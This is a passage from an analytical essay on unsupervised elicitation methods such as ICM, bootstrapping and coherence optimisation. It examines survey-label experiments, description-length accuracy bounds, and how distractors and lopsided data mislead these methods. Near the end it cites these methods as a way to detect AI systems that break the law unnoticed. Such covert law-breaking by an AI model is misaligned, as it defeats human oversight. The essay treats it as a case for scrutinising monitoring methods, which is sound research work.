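Whether this is a bad lot depends on what counts as a candidate. If the candidates are labellings, it is not a bad lot, because the labelling that always prefers the sun poem is one of the 2ⁿ possibilities and contains no contradictions. That labelling might have a high score, since a model that has read a hundred pairs in which the sun poem wins should easily predict the next. The search may have failed because another labelling scored higher, or because it never reached this one. The researchers know the sun labelling, so they could find out which by comparing its score with that of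 the labelling the search returned.

The candidates could also be the concepts that the model associates with a "better" poem. They are then a bad lot, because nothing in the instructions or in ordinary ideas about poetry connects quality with the sun. The researchers explain the failure this way, saying that the concept is not "salient" to the model. This second reading suggests a simple remedy: state the preference in the prompt. Wen, Ankner and colleagues accordingly say in *Unsupervised Elicitation*, a short account of the first version of the work, that people still have to describe the task.

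The survey experiments show how much such a description can affect the labels. Mahbub and colleagues told the model whose opinions to label, such as those of Democrats, Republicans or people in a particular country. The resulting labels were as useful as the real survey answers for predicting how the group would answer other questions. For American political groups, the model reached 81.9 per cent accuracy with ICM's labels and 81.0 per cent with the real answers, and for countries it reached 71.7 and 71.2 per cent.

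Democrats and Republicans disagree about many of these questions, so they cannot both be right, yet the same search recovers a coherent set of answers for each group. This supports the claim by Farquhar and colleagues that models represent the opinions of many groups. It also means the most coherent labelling depends on the prompt. Even if a prompt asks only for the truth, the search may find the opinions of whoever the model associates with such prompts.

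The method made no significant difference for Nigeria, Russia or American Independents, and lowered accuracy for Brazil. Mahbub and colleagues found that people could help most by answering the questions whose labels were hardest to predict from the rest. If the labels were about truth, this would direct human effort to places where the model's labels conflict, but not to a widespread misconception, because its labels all fit together.

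### Coherence as description length

*Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization* (Qiu, Ismail and colleagues, 2026) offers a theory of why methods like ICM work. It defines the coherence of a set of answers as the logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the whole set. In its example, a person says which sauce they use on burgers and which on fries. The model gives a probability of 0.3 to mayonnaise on both, and 0.175 to each of the four pairs that combine mustard or some other sauce on burgers with ketchup or some other sauce on fries. Mustard is more probable than mayonnaise on burgers alone (0.35 against 0.3), but mayonnaise on both is the most probable pair and therefore the most coherent.

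The most coherent set of answers is also the one with the shortest description in a code based on the model. An efficient code gives shorter messages to more probable sets, so a set with probability p takes about log₂(1/p) bits. Mayonnaise on both takes 1.7 bits, and each of the other pairs takes 2.5.

ICM's score differs slightly from this definition because it predicts each label from *all* the others, not only from those before it. The difference can be important. Suppose the model gives mayonnaise on both a probability of only 0.01 and each of the other four pairs 0.2475. Anyone who has mayonnaise on one still has it on the other, so mutual predictability gives that pair a perfect score. By the definition of Qiu and colleagues, it is the least coherent of the five, at 6.6 bits against 2.0 for each of the others. A conspiracy theory could have the same structure, with each belief easy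 to predict from the rest but the whole very improbable.

Their guarantee of accuracy applies when people know the correct answers to N questions, drawn at random from the full set. The method then chooses answers that do well on those N questions and have a short description. Let B be the number of bits it takes to describe the correct answers to *all* the questions, and δ the chance that the guarantee fails. Then

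accuracy ≥ 1 − √[(4B + 2 log₂ e + 2 log₂(1/δ)) ÷ N]

With 10,000 labelled questions and a 5 per cent chance of failure, the guaranteed accuracy is about 80 per cent if B is 100 bits and about 55 per cent if B is 500. With 1,000 questions and 100 bits, it is 36 per cent. The guarantee is stronger when the model's probabilities are closer to the process that generates correct answers, because the model then needs fewer bits to describe those answers.

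Qiu and colleagues also prove that, among the models for measuring description length, the one closest to that process guarantees the highest worst-case accuracy. They conclude that a pretrained model is the natural choice because it has learned from the largest available sample. They add that the method with the best guarantee may not be the best in practice, and that they have not compared theirs with the alternatives.

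ICM uses no labelled questions, so N is zero and the formula guarantees nothing. They answer that the supervision already happened during pretraining, and conjecture that maximising coherence alone is then equivalent to the version with labels, given the right number of unlabelled questions. They call their argument for this heuristic because it assumes, without proof, that a model's total training loss is roughly proportional to its errors and that averages over questions stabilise as the number of questions grows. The label-free case, which is the one that matters for questions nobody can answer, therefore rests on the conjecture.

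It also assumes that pretraining text is a sample of correct answers, when the text is a sample of what people write. What people write about capital cities is nearly always correct, but what they wrote about chemistry in 1770 often was not. A model trained on the books of that time would need few bits to describe the false theory of phlogiston.

Qiu and colleagues consider whether their method might find a set of answers that is coherent but false. They reply that pretraining makes most such sets improbable, because these contradict much of what the model has read. They say the method needs the correct answers to have a shorter description than an average set of answers drawn from the model. Without labels, that is not enough. In the knuckle example, the correct labelling could have a far shorter description than average and still a longer one than a labelling based on one misconception.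 Qiu and colleagues leave open whether the available information singles out one best set of answers.

Their experiments suggest that too much coherence can be harmful. They ran a search of this kind with a small Llama model on school maths problems. Average accuracy rose from 25 per cent to 36 per cent after 40 rounds, but the best round of each run averaged 46 per cent, so much of the gain had often disappeared by the end. Picking the best rounds by their accuracy somewhat inflates the 46 per cent figure. They suggest stopping early, but, as with ICM on Alpaca, knowing when to stop requires correct answers.

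In another experiment, which they describe as lightly cherry-picked, they ran the search on twelve science questions and four emotional ones. The science answers gradually took on the style of the emotional ones, until an answer about photosynthesis called it "a sacred invitation to explore the remarkable, infinite creativity of biochemical becoming". The experiment measured style, not correctness, but it illustrates how selecting for coherence can favor any uniformity that makes one answer easier to predict from another.

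### A privilege that people can test

The condition that the model must be close to the process that generates correct answers resembles the reply van Fraassen called privilege, the claim that people are naturally good at thinking of the right hypotheses. Both are meant to justify trusting the winning candidate because of where the candidates or their ranking came from. Van Fraassen objected that natural selection rewards only past success, and the condition on the model has the same weakness, because pretraining rewards a model for predicting text that people have already written.

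The comparison fails in two ways. Privilege is about whether the truth gets onto the list, but ICM's list already contains every labelling, so closeness affects only how high the correct one ranks. More importantly, people can test closeness. They can take questions with known answers and compare how many bits the model needs to describe those answers with how many it needs to describe popular mistakes. If the mistakes take fewer bits, the search will probably go wrong. Nobody can run such a test on scientists' ability to think of true theories about unobservable things, because it would require a list of the true theories.

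But the test result applies only to the kinds of question in the test. The guarantee assumes that the labelled questions are a random sample of all the questions, and questions that nobody can answer never get into the sample. A model might need 0.1 bits per question for school maths and 3 bits per question for unsolved problems in medicine, and the test would measure only the first figure. For the unsolved problems, the researcher has to assume that the model's closeness carries over, which is again an assumption of privilege.

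### When something is more salient than truth

Most benchmarks are also easy because truth is the most salient difference between the labels. Canavan and colleagues built datasets where it isn't. They used a method often called bootstrapping instead of ICM. It takes less compute, and earlier work had found that it gives similarly accurate labels. The model labels the claims, the researchers put those labels in its prompt, and the model labels the claims again. The researchers also ran CCS and other probes for comparison.

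In one test, each maths problem had one correct and one incorrect solution, and the prompt mentioned that a professor had given one of the two answers, chosen at random. This lowered the accuracy of most methods by more than 10 percentage points. Adding punctuation to one solution instead lowered it by less than 5 points for most methods, and changing the solution's tense lowered it by less than 2. The professor's opinion, the distraction that looks most like evidence, thus reduced accuracy the most. Cluster normalisation, the method of Laurito and colleagues, did not noticeably help the probes when the prompt included that opinion.

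They also used naturally occurring pairs of features. When the prompt asked about the accuracy of political statements, only a combination of many PCA probes avoided sorting them by political leaning. When it asked whether online comments were sexually explicit, every method except bootstrapping tracked toxicity at least about as closely as explicitness. So a different method resisted the distracting feature in each dataset.

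Many real tasks, such as finding the rare malicious program among thousands of safe ones, also have lopsided data. Canavan and colleagues gave the methods sequences of computer commands of which 99 or 100 per cent were safe. They measured how often each method ranked a malicious sequence as more suspicious than a safe one, where guessing gives 50 per cent. None of the methods that learned from these data exceeded 75 per cent. A probe trained with labels on the much easier task of comparing numbers reached 87 per cent with the 70-billion-parameter Llama model but only 67 per cent with the 8-billion-parameter one.

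The last test mixed maths solutions with political opinions that have no correct answer. A good method would be confident about the maths and undecided about the politics, but the label-free methods were about as confident about both. *3 Challenges and 2 Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* (Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2026), a summary of the same work, adds that bootstrapping ended up marking all the politically liberal answers as correct. The candidate set here is a bad lot, because no assignment of True and False to the political claims is correct. Bootstrapping still produced a coherent set of labels, since a consistent political outlook makes each label easy to predict from the others.

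These results limit what success on checkable questions can show. ICM's labels might follow the truth as far as the model represents it, or they might follow what well-informed people say. On TruthfulQA and GSM8K the two give nearly the same labels, so a high score is about equally probable under either hypothesis and is little evidence for one over the other. The author-gender task does distinguish them, because people did badly on it and its answers did not come from human judgement. Making a case for trusting the method beyond human ability would take more benchmarks like this, with answers from records, measurements or later events.

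Even then, the questions would have to resemble the ones people want to use the method on. Bloggers often mention facts that reveal their gender, so the pretraining text presumably contains many correct answers, although readers guess badly from a single post. It contains few correct answers to questions that nobody has settled. Canavan and colleagues give the example of using such methods to detect AI systems that break the law in ways people would not notice. No correct labels would exist to check the method against, and they warn that its failure could go unnoticed until it caused a catastrophe.
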